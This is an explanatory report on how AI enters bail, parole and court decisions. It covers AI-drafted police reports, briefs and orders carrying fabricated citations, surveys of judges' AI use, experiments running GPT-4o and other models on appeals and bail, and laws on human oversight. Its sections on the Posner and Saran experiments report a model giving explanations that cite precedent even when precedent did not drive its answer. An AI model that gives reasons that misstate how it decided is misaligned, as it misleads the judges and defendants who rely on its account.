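A lawyer who finds a wrong answer in a COMPAS assessment cannot tell the judge how much it changed the score, if at all. No defendant could discover drift or badly fitted weights at a hearing, because that takes thousands of other people's records, so the agency that runs the tool has to look for them.

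A California ruling limits the damage a wrong score can do, although the case was not about scores. The state's supreme court decided *Kowalczyk* unanimously in April 2026. According to the San Francisco Public Defender's Office (2026), judges may no longer use unaffordable bail to jail people accused of misdemeanors or of felonies that are neither violent nor sexual. People accused of violent felonies, for whom a mistaken violence flag could do the most harm, do not have this protection.

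## What changes when AI writes the papers a judge reads?

Language models can influence custody decisions without producing a risk score. Police use them to draft arrest reports, and some prosecutors have used them to write briefs. A model could also summarise a long prison file for a parole panel that has only a few minutes to read it. The judge or panel then relies on statements that may not have come from anyone who saw the events or read the cases, and usually cannot tell which ones.

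Errors in these papers can be harder to catch than errors in a PSA. A lawyer can check the PSA's nine facts against court records, but the police narrative is often the only account of the arrest in the file. In Utah, judges make the first decision about release using only the papers, and no defence lawyer is there to dispute the narrative.

### From a recording to a report

Draft One is a report-writing tool from Axon, the dominant seller of police body cameras. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer edits and signs the report, and in many departments a supervisor then approves it. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has suggested that the tool could free up 25% of an officer's time, according to *police*, a page of the technology blog Techdirt's mostly critical coverage of policing. Other tools start from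 the officer's own account instead of camera audio.

Errors can enter at each step. A sound recording does not capture the smell of alcohol or a suspect's stagger, so these appear in the report only if the officer mentions them. The microphone also picks up unrelated sounds. In Heber City, Utah, the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and a tool produced a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog. Transcription can drop a "not" or attribute a remark to the wrong person. The model may then fill a gap with something that is common in such reports but did not happen.

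In the last step, the officer reviews the draft. An officer who writes a report from scratch has to recall each event, while one who reviews a draft only has to recognise it, which probably makes a plausible mistake easier to accept.

A small change of wording in a police report can affect the advice a judge gets on bail. Suppose a shop assistant tells police that Sam, our invented defendant, pushed past her on his way out, but the AI's draft of the police report says he pushed her. The theft now looks like a robbery. A violent charge would raise his violence points on the PSA from one to three, one short of a flag, and every answer on the PSA sheet would still match the records. In Dane County, some serious violent charges also led to advice to set cash bail whatever the scores.

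### The Arizona release

Soon after midnight on October 29, 2026, an Arizona state trooper stopped Anthony Quidera on Interstate 10 in Phoenix. According to the trooper's report, Quidera was driving at 100 miles an hour, smelled of alcohol, had open containers in the car and showed all six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The probable-cause statement ended with a disclosure that Truleo AI had helped generate it and that all the facts came from the officer. Henderson (2026) quotes the disclosure in full in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*.

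Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, decided that he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. He said it might also have produced the officer's signature. He therefore could not find probable cause and released Quidera. The case could still go forward, as ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) explains. Quidera then missed a court date on November 12.

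Arizona's courts had recent reason to be wary of AI. On September 30, the state's court of appeals had ordered a new sentencing hearing in a manslaughter case because the judge had considered an AI-generated video of the dead victim speaking.

There is a good argument for Fenzel's decision. A probable-cause statement counts as evidence because an officer swears to it, and nobody cross-examines the officer at this stage. State police rules require troopers to compare a draft with body-camera footage and correct any errors, and a supervisor must review the report before it becomes official. Fenzel could not tell from the disclosure what the software had contributed, what the trooper had done to check it, or whether a supervisor had reviewed the report. The ruling also left prosecutors free to come back with better evidence.

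On the other side, probable cause is a low standard, and the report contained specific claims that anyone with the footage could check. Police reports were full of stock phrases long before AI, and an officer who swears to a false sentence is responsible for it whoever wrote the first draft. The ruling also penalises honesty, because Fenzel would likely have found probable cause if the trooper had left out the disclosure.

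The missed court date is a weaker objection. Fenzel was deciding whether there was enough evidence of a crime, not whether Quidera would return to court, and a finding of probable cause would not necessarily have kept Quidera in jail. On balance, though, refusing to weigh the statement at all seems too strict. If the 48-hour limit allowed, the trooper could have confirmed the main facts under oath by phone, which would have dealt with most of the problem.

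Fenzel went less far in his next case. On November 12, police in Gilbert arrested a woman after a family dispute, and the officer disclosed using Draft One. Fenzel rejected the felony assault charge because, by the officer's own account, the woman had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two misdemeanors, but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew little about how much AI had contributed. Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) describes both rulings.

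### What a disclosure can tell a judge

On November 10, the county's prosecutors emailed police agencies about how to disclose the use of AI in their narratives, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, a report for the television station ABC15 (Grigg, 2026). The prosecutors admitted that they did not know exactly what judges wanted, but offered a sample statement. In it, the officer declares that AI was used "solely as an administrative writing aid", for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

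This disclosure gives a judge more information than the Truleo one did, but it may not be accurate for every tool. Draft One writes the first version of the narrative from a recording, so it affects which events the report includes and how it describes them. An officer who used it would have trouble honestly calling it a writing aid. A standard paragraph also has the same weakness as Wisconsin's written warnings about COMPAS, because it cannot show a judge which sentence in a particular report is wrong.

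Some states require police by law to disclose when they use AI to write reports. Utah's Senate Bill 180, passed in 2025, requires a notice on police reports that contain AI-generated text, and the author must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires officers to name the program and sign to confirm that the facts are correct. Their agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on.

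Keeping the first draft is the most useful of these requirements. A defence lawyer could compare it with the recording and the final report to see what the officer corrected or failed to correct. A draft that the officer submitted unchanged after 30 seconds would deserve closer scrutiny. But this will mostly help later in a case, because the judge at the first hearing gets the final report, and the defendant may have spent weeks in jail by the time a lawyer obtains the draft.

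### When AI supplies the fact

A Kentucky case involved facial recognition, a different use of AI. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. His complaint alleges that Kilmer failed to verify the match properly, although the police department's policy treats such matches only as leads.

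On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity for now, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether Osorio's account is right.

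Meredith also saw good reason to believe that the judge would not have issued the arrest warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. In the Arizona case, the trooper claimed to have seen everything in the report and disclosed the software that helped to write it, and the suspect went free. In Kentucky, software had supplied the central fact, the judge did not get a full explanation, and an innocent man went to jail. A judge reading a police statement has more reason to ask who or what identified the suspect than who wrote the sentences.

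Courts have not settled how much police must tell the judge. In an Ohio case, *State v. Tolbert*, a detective described a facial recognition match as an "identification" without mentioning the software. The trial court excluded the evidence, but an appeals court reversed that order in September 2025, according to *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* from the ACLU of Ohio, which had supported the defendant. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, though others may not have come to light.

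### Invented cases in arguments for detention

Language models sometimes produce citations to court decisions that do not exist. Government lawyers have filed false citations in cases about whether to keep someone locked up, even though anyone with a legal database can check a citation in about a minute.

In one Michigan case, an immigration judge had granted a man release on a $35,000 bond. The government appealed, and a regulation automatically stopped him from posting the bond for up to 90 days. He asked a federal court to let him pay. The Justice Department replied that courts could not second-guess bond decisions, and quoted a 2018 appeals ruling, *Taylor v. Hott*. Judge Hala Jarbou could not find the ruling or the quotation, and the page cited belonged to a case about commercial arbitration.

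Jarbou concluded that AI had probably produced the citation. She warned the government but imposed no penalty, according to extracts from her order in Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* (2026). The 90 days ran out before she ruled and the man could then post his bond, so the false citation did not decide the case.

The best-documented example comes from Nevada County, California. Kyle Kjoller was in jail awaiting trial and asked the state's court of appeal to rule his detention unlawful. On September 4, 2025, prosecutor Madison Maxwell filed a brief arguing that he should stay in jail. The brief cited three cases that don't exist. The citations led instead to decisions about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon, about a disputed arbitration clause, and about uninsured drivers.

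Kjoller's lawyers count six briefs with fabricated citations in four cases (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026, *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*). One brief cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions, and only one of them was real and cited accurately throughout. On August 28, a trial judge raised the problem with the office's second-in-command, Lydia Stuart. Stuart later told the court that the office had immediately warned its staff not to rely on AI, but Maxwell still filed the Kjoller brief a week later.

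This is the defence's account, but prosecutors conceded its main point in February 2026, when they admitted that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI errors, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*. Maxwell has sworn that Stuart urged prosecutors to use AI without giving them a policy or training, and then refused to let her report the mistakes at once. She cannot say for certain which errors were her own. Johnson (2026) reports her account in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*. The office did not immediately respond to his questions about it.

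Despite the false citations, the appeals court ordered a new bail hearing for Kjoller, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*. It also found his detention unlawful, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Press Releases*. He was later convicted of several felony firearms charges, Government Technology reports. The appeals court twice refused to punish the prosecutors, but in January 2026 the state's supreme court told it to reconsider. In August, the appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate.

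Defence lawyers had the time and skill to find these errors, though one of them asked for $23,000 in fees for the work. A lawyer with only minutes to prepare for a bail hearing is much less likely to look up the prosecutor's cases. Scholars who wrote to the California Supreme Court in support of an investigation warned that false quotations and misstated rulings from real cases are harder to detect than nonexistent cases (*Kjoller v. Superior Court Scholars Amicus Letter*, 2025). To find them, someone has to read the decision.

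### How many errors get past the readers?

Police departments defend AI drafting by pointing to the people who read each report. How well these readers guard against errors depends on whether each one checks the report and whether different readers catch different mistakes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of AI-drafted reports contain a serious error, and that an officer, a supervisor and a judge read each one. If each reader independently catches half of the errors that reach them, the share of reports with an error falls to 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%. If only the officer checks and the others trust the officer, the share stays at 1%, four times as high.

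The same thing can happen even if everyone reads carefully. Suppose half of the errors are obvious, like the frog, and the other half are invisible to anyone who has not watched the recording. Each reader would catch half of the errors in a fresh pile of drafts, but they would all catch the same half. For 10,000 drafts, the results would be:

| | In the drafts | After the officer | After the supervisor | After the judge |
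|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader independently catches half | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Only the officer checks | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone checks, but half the errors are invisible on paper | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is probably closest to what happens with police reports. A judge can notice that a story is absurd or contradicts itself, but cannot tell from the page whether a witness said what is written there. It would help if one of the three readers compared the draft with the recording, as Arizona's state police require their troopers to do, but adding a fourth reader would not. Fenzel in effect refused to assume that anyone had made this comparison.

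The 2% is made up because good measurements of how often these drafts contain serious errors are hard to find. The Nevada County briefs don't show the rate, since they came to light because they were bad. The prosecutors there reviewed 18 months of their own briefs and reported only "minor" citation problems, but Kjoller's lawyers say the prosecutors did not explain how they had checked.

A police department that keeps the AI's first drafts, as departments in California must, could estimate how often the drafts contain serious errors by comparing a random sample with the recordings. If 2% had serious errors, a sample of 400 would contain about eight. The department should also check reports that officers wrote themselves, because officers mishear witnesses and misremember events too, and it needs both error rates to tell whether the software has made reports less accurate.

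## Do judges use language models, and how would a model decide?

Many American judges have tried language models, mostly for legal research, and a few say they use them to make decisions. In one experiment, a model's rulings on a legal appeal followed precedent more closely than federal judges' rulings did. In a test on bail, however, four smaller models matched the real decisions less often than a rule of always granting bail would have.

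### What judges use AI for

The best evidence on federal judges comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they surveyed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. The judges reported these uses, among others:

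| Use | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other court filings | 2.7% |
| Drafting them | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last figure is two of the 110 judges who answered the question. The questionnaire did not define "make decisions", so the two judges may have meant something as minor as scheduling. If the replies were typical, about 30 federal judges would give the same answer, but with so few replies the true number could be from a handful to more than 100.

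Some use probably went unreported. Fifteen judges reported using particular AI tools but later in the same survey said they did not use AI in their work, and some judges did not know whether their staff used it. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI-written memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake.

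Magistrate judges, who handle most bail hearings in federal court, were the most likely to use AI every day, though only four of the 32 who replied did so. The survey had no question about whether they used it for bail.

State courts make far more bail decisions, but the evidence on these courts is weaker. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) surveyed 116 judges and other court staff. About half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research. Among all respondents, the most common use was drafting and editing documents, which could mean emails as well as orders. Most relied on public tools such as ChatGPT. One judge, who had lost a clerk to budget cuts, used AI to transcribe hearings and compare cases with the law. Thomson Reuters sells AI research tools to courts, so it has an interest in showing high demand.

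A year earlier, 17% of 443 respondents said their court used generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). That question was about courts rather than individuals, so the two surveys do not show how fast use has grown.

### An AI clerk in Los Angeles

Some courts are now paying for tools that draft rulings. The company Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into what it calls an AI clerk. It announced a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court (Learned Hand, 2025). Its chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, has since said that courts in 10 states use the product (KFI AM 640, *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, 2026). The software checks each sentence of a draft order against the sources it cites. The company says it also tests for accuracy and bias, but it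 had not published results by the spring of 2026.

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing an AI tool in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that six judges and their research attorneys were using the tool in civil cases to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often share with the parties before a hearing. A spokesperson said the court tested it only on motions that judges had already decided, although the contract allows its use in live cases.

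The contract also covers criminal motions to exclude evidence and requests from convicted people for another chance at freedom. Riverside County, also in Southern California, has a $10,000 agreement and uses the tool for research memos. When Klapper asked which tasks were most laborious, Riverside court officials suggested that in criminal cases they were the ones with the largest paper records, including parole revocation. Neither county was using the tool for revocation, but revocation decides whether someone on parole goes back to prison, so the suggestion shows how a research tool could come to influence custody.

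### Orders that judges had to withdraw

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented citations. An intern had used generative AI in one case and a law clerk had used it in the other, and neither judge caught the errors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). Wingate's order, which temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs, named plaintiffs who were not part of the lawsuit, misquoted the law and cited cases that do not seem to exist (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025)).

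A Georgia appeals court also overturned a divorce order because the trial judge had relied on fake cases. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* quotes Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, on why such mistakes are worse when judges make them than when lawyers do: "When judges do it, it becomes the law."

All three were civil cases with written rulings that the losing side could check. In the two federal cases, the parties pointed out the errors. A bail order is often a few lines long and may cite nothing. An AI error behind it would therefore more likely be a misread criminal record or police report, and the defendant would see only the amount of bail.

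### Can someone sue a judge for letting AI decide?

In August 2023 a Nevada family court judge, Mari Parlade, denied five motions from T. Matthew Phillips because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said his motions had the heading, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that the judge had left the decision entirely to AI, and sued her in federal court. Yona describes the case in *No Can Sue*.

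Judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling with no human thought behind it was not a judicial act. On August 12, 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", that the dispute was about a case before Parlade, and that nothing suggested Parlade had acted outside her role. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the reasoning at length and points out that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all. The missed heading does not show that she did, since a person skimming the motions could also have missed it.

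Navarro's ruling means only that someone in Phillips's position must appeal instead of suing the judge. She did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may lawfully hand over a decision to it. To raise AI in an appeal, someone would need to know that the judge had used it, and Phillips's only evidence was the capital letters.

Judges also have a reason not to talk publicly about using AI. In February 2026 a federal appeals court criticised a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* how he used AI in an election case. The court warned that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", although it was not sure that the interview was about the case under appeal (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026)).

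### One appeal, decided 100 times

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested a language model with an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 students. The model, judges and students all decided the same appeal, adapted from a real one at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting an army that committed them. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

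Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's attitude after the war. Some participants received an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. Others received one that required it, which favoured reversal. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. This difference should not have affected the answer to the legal question.

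Posner and Saran put each of the four versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times, for 100 runs in all. The trial judgment and the earlier rulings were too long for the model, so they had it summarise these documents first. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences the study reports:

| Defendant | Earlier ruling favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
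| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o and the judges differed most in the first row. When the earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction, all the judges upheld the conviction of the man who mocked the tribunal, but most reversed that of the man who showed regret. GPT-4o upheld the conviction nearly every time for both men.

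When the earlier ruling favoured reversal instead, GPT-4o's overall rate of upholding the conviction fell from 98% to 76%, and the students' fell from 92% to 60%. The judges' rate rose from 65% to 86%, the opposite of what precedent suggested, but with only about eight judges for each version, that rise could be due to chance.

GPT-4o therefore followed precedent more closely than the judges did, but it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs where precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail and it learned from texts that reflect this. The earlier rulings were not binding, so these answers were not necessarily legal errors.

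Posner and Saran then ran GPT-4o at other settings and tried six other models. In 12 of these 14 reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1. The newest model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, differed from the judges by almost 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Companies have released stronger models since, but these results give no reason to expect that a more advanced model will rule more like a judge.

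### Is the model a better judge or a worse one?

The case for the model is that people in the same legal position should get the same result, whether or not they are likeable. GPT-4o's reasons also always fitted its decision, while three of the 31 judges, who had only an hour, wrote reasons that supported the opposite result. In a second experiment, on which state's law should govern a car accident claim, most models' answers again followed the law, while neither the law nor sympathy influenced the 61 judges.

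Posner and Saran are inclined to doubt that GPT-4o decided better than the judges. They argue that judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would produce a bad result, and that this flexibility is part of what makes them good at the job. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o decided like the students. If it was better than the judges, then the students must be too, which Posner and Saran find implausible.

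That argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be better at applying a rule to agreed facts and still be worse at everything else a judge does, such as managing a trial or telling whether a witness is lying. The experiment shows that the model and the judges decided differently, but not which decisions were better. It also doesn't show that the judges had good reasons for departing from precedent, since none of them mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions.

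Bail differs from the appeal, where the parties had agreed on the facts and the answer depended on the meaning of a few legal texts, all in the file. A bail judge has to predict what someone will do, often from incomplete records, and then decide how much risk to accept. The judge can learn from precedent which factors to weigh, but not whether Sam will come to court. The New York bail model that Kleinberg and colleagues tested was at least trained on records of who missed court. An off-the-shelf language model has no such training on local defendants, so if it puts Sam's risk at 20%, nobody should assume that the figure is calibrated.

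Ignoring the defendant's regret helped in the appeal, because regret had no bearing on whether the defendant was guilty of aiding war crimes. The same habit could do harm in parole decisions, since a parole board may reasonably want to know whether an applicant regrets the crime.

### Asking again, or asking differently

Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 runs with the same instructions and the same "seeds", numbers that are supposed to make a model's output repeatable. The overall pattern held, but 24 of the 100 outcomes changed.

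The seeds may have made no difference. If a model upholds a conviction 72% of the time, two independent runs on the same file will reach different outcomes about 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28). The same calculation for all four versions predicts about 20 changes in 100, close to the 24 that occurred. Most of the predicted changes are in the two versions where precedent favoured reversal, so the model's answer would be least stable in those cases, which may be the ones where a judge most wants help.

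People are inconsistent too. The Harris County magistrates matched their own earlier bail decisions 76% of the time, though the cases were similar rather than identical. A court could make a model more consistent by running each file through it 25 times and using the most common answer. It should then show the judge how the answers split, because 18 to 7 is much less certain than 25 to 0.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, as real judges often do, its answers still did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was, but they stopped depending on precedent. When they asked it to act as a legal scholar assessing the trial court's decision, precedent had a stronger effect than before. They reported that it also became more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic man, the reverse of what the judges did.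 Even trivial wording changes can alter a model's output, so they could not be sure that the content of the new instructions caused these shifts.

GPT-4.1 tended to follow precedent at one randomness setting and to go against it at a slightly lower one. A court that buys such a tool would need to test the exact instructions and settings it plans to use, and retest them whenever the vendor changes either.

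### Bail decisions from a photograph and a case report

Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by Appearances?*, tested four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on bail decisions. They could not find a dataset with both photographs and bail files, so they combined case reports from Indian courts with photographs of Illinois prisoners. They paired each report with photographs of Black and white men and women, and asked each model whether to grant bail. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the Indian judge's decision.

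The models were correct between 42% and 58% of the time. The published error rates imply that the judges had granted bail in about 63% of cases, so always granting it would have been correct more often than any of the four models. When a model denied bail, the judge had usually granted it. The models rated their confidence as high in about 68% of these wrongful denials, so a judge could not have relied on a model's stated confidence to spot them.

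The models denied bail slightly more often to men than to women, but no difference between the four groups was statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring about race. The photographs had nothing to do with the cases, so they should never have changed a decision. The group averages do not show how often they did, because if one man's photograph turned a grant into a denial and another's did the reverse, the averages would stay the same.

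Basu and colleagues then tried several corrections:

| Version of the models | Correct answers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 42–58% |
| With three similar past cases added to each file | 52–65% |
| With further training on past bail decisions | 41–72% |
| With both | 66–74% |
| With both, plus labels for the type of offense | 68–76% |

During the extra training, Basu and colleagues hid the photographs so that the models would learn only from the facts of each case. The best model did about 13 percentage points better than a rule of always granting bail. Still, in roughly three out of ten cases where that model denied bail, the judge had granted it. They concluded that such models were not fit for use in real courts.

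These were small models, and larger ones would probably do better. A bigger problem is that the test scored models on how often they agreed with judges, so a model that scored 100% would repeat every mistake the judges had made. The results also don't show whether the people a model released would come back to court.

### Reasons that may not explain the answer

A language model's written reasons might expose a mistake, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. But they do not necessarily describe how the model produced its recommendation, and they may make a bad recommendation harder to dismiss than a bare score would be.

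In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy. Precedent then no longer had a measurable effect on its decisions, yet 89% of its explanations still cited precedent. In another test, they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who gives weight to the practical and social effects of a ruling. It still upheld the conviction, but now cited the realities of modern warfare to justify the result.

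Human explanations can mislead in the same way, as when the judges did not mention sympathy. But a court can test a model's explanation by removing a fact and running the case again, which it cannot do with a judge, who can't forget a fact on request. Suppose a model advises cash bail for Sam and cites his missed court date. Staff could delete the missed date, run the file another 25 times and see whether the advice changes. If it does not, the missed date was probably not the reason.

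The other question is how much a draft influences the judge who reads it. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that courts might "get stuck to that initial analysis". The district attorney, Nathan Hochman, has a similar worry about tentative rulings. The court says it evaluates Learned Hand by the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. A draft could meet these standards and still lead a judge to a decision they would not have reached alone.

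The Los Angeles court could measure that influence with the old motions it already uses for testing. It could give each motion to several judges who had not seen it before. Half of them, chosen at random, would also get a draft, and the rest would get only the parties' papers. Some drafts should deliberately argue for the wrong result, to show how often judges notice.

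## Do rules requiring a human decision work?

Rules requiring a human decision can stop a government from leaving cases entirely to software, but an official can satisfy most of them with a quick signature. They do little to make the official think about the case, and a legislature that wants a score to determine the outcome can usually write an exception.

Three situations are useful for comparing rules that require a human decision. In the first, a judge signs every recommendation within seconds. In the second, a statute bars a parole board from hearing a prisoner whose risk score is too high, as in Louisiana. In the third, a judge deciding bail reads only an AI summary of the file.

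In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) sorted 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world by their approach to human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen emphasised that a person must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined the word precisely, but it generally meant that the person could override the system, understood how it worked and considered other information.

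### How Virginia's law became weaker

Virginia's 2025 law on AI in criminal justice, HB 1642, requires very little, although the original bill was strict. Its sponsor, the Democratic delegate Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent over-reliance on tools that he considered often biased and opaque, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). His original text, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), required a qualified person to review and approve any AI recommendation before anyone used it in a decision about pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole. It also required a record of the recommendation and of the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it.

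On January 17, a Virginia General Assembly committee rewrote the bill and removed the duty to record reasons. The version that both chambers passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1642* (2025), forbade only decisions made "solely on the basis of" an AI recommendation or prediction. Governor Glenn Youngkin then proposed adding language about a human decision-maker and removing a clause that let people challenge the use of AI, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025).

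The bill became law on April 2 (VPAP's *HB1642*, 2025) and took effect on July 1 (The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes*, 2025). The final text, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), kept the clause on challenges but dropped the word "solely". The judge or other responsible official must make the decision, and nobody may make one without "the involvement of a human decision-maker". That wording was in force in June 2026, but the policy tracker MultiState still describes the law as a ban on relying solely on AI.

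Removing the word matters if a judge signs every recommendation within seconds. Under the earlier wording, a defendant could argue that the judge had relied only on the recommendation. Now the state can reply that a human was involved. The defendant could still argue that a judge who never opened the file did not really make the decision, but the law does not require any record that would help to prove it.

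The original bill applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it would probably also have overridden an existing parole bar like Louisiana's, though a later legislature could still have created a new one. The enacted law lacks that phrase. It might stop a prison department from setting its own cut-off, but it probably would not stop the legislature from imposing one.

Neither version helps when a judge reads only a summary, because both deal with recommendations and predictions, and a summary may contain neither. However, the definition covers any algorithm that analyses data to make a recommendation or prediction, so even a simple points table like the PSA appears to count.

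### Other American rules

Illinois has a stronger law. Since September 2023, its courts have not been allowed to deny pretrial release based on a risk tool alone, and if a court uses one, the defence must receive the scoring system. A judge could get around the first rule by mentioning the charge as well as the score. But the prosecution must also justify detention at a hearing by clear and convincing evidence, which probably protects defendants more than the rule about scores does. Wisconsin's limits from the *Loomis* case have the same loophole, since a judge only has to give other reasons for the sentence.

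Court policies on generative AI tend to be least strict about judges' own decisions. In July 2025, California's Judicial Council adopted a rule requiring every court that allows generative AI to have a policy on it. The rule covers court staff and the work judges do outside their cases. For judges' work on cases, the council adopted only an advisory standard. Interim guidance for the federal courts, also from July 2025, cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI. A judge who reads only an AI summary could honestly claim to have followed that guidance, because the judge chose the outcome.

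Federal agencies have firmer instructions. In April 2025, the White House's budget office gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The safeguards include testing before use, human oversight and a way to appeal decisions, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. These instructions cover agencies such as the Bureau of Prisons but not courts or states, so they would not help in any of the three situations. An earlier US Department of Justice report covered AI in bail, sentencing and parole, but it was written to fulfill an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

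State rules may not last. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* reports that in March 2026 the White House called for a federal policy that would override state AI laws. It is unclear whether such a policy would affect a state's rules for its own judges.

### Europe and India

The European Union's AI Act regulates the tool and the organisation using it more than the decision itself. Its list of "high-risk" uses, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Recital 61 of the Act, also reproduced by the firm, lists possible bias, errors and opacity as the reasons. Developers will have to design such systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Courts will have to assign competent, trained people to oversee them.

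These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. A court that starts using a tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

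Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, they will cover some AI summaries. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a European Commission guide, treats software that drafts judgments as high-risk, but not software that only transcribes. Transcription software that also summarises or selects the key arguments may be high-risk. A tool that checks a judge's finished draft for overlooked facts is exempt, as long as it does not suggest how to resolve them. The guide therefore treats AI more leniently when the judge has already reached a view. Kiejnich-Kruk (2026), in *The AI Act*, discusses why these provisions are hard to interpret. It is also uncertain whether a simple points table counts as AI.

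An older EU directive on police and criminal justice data is more relevant to a parole bar. It restricts fully automated decisions. A country can authorise them by law, but must at least give the person a right to human intervention. Louisiana offers a prisoner with a disqualifying score nothing similar, except the chance to request commutation.

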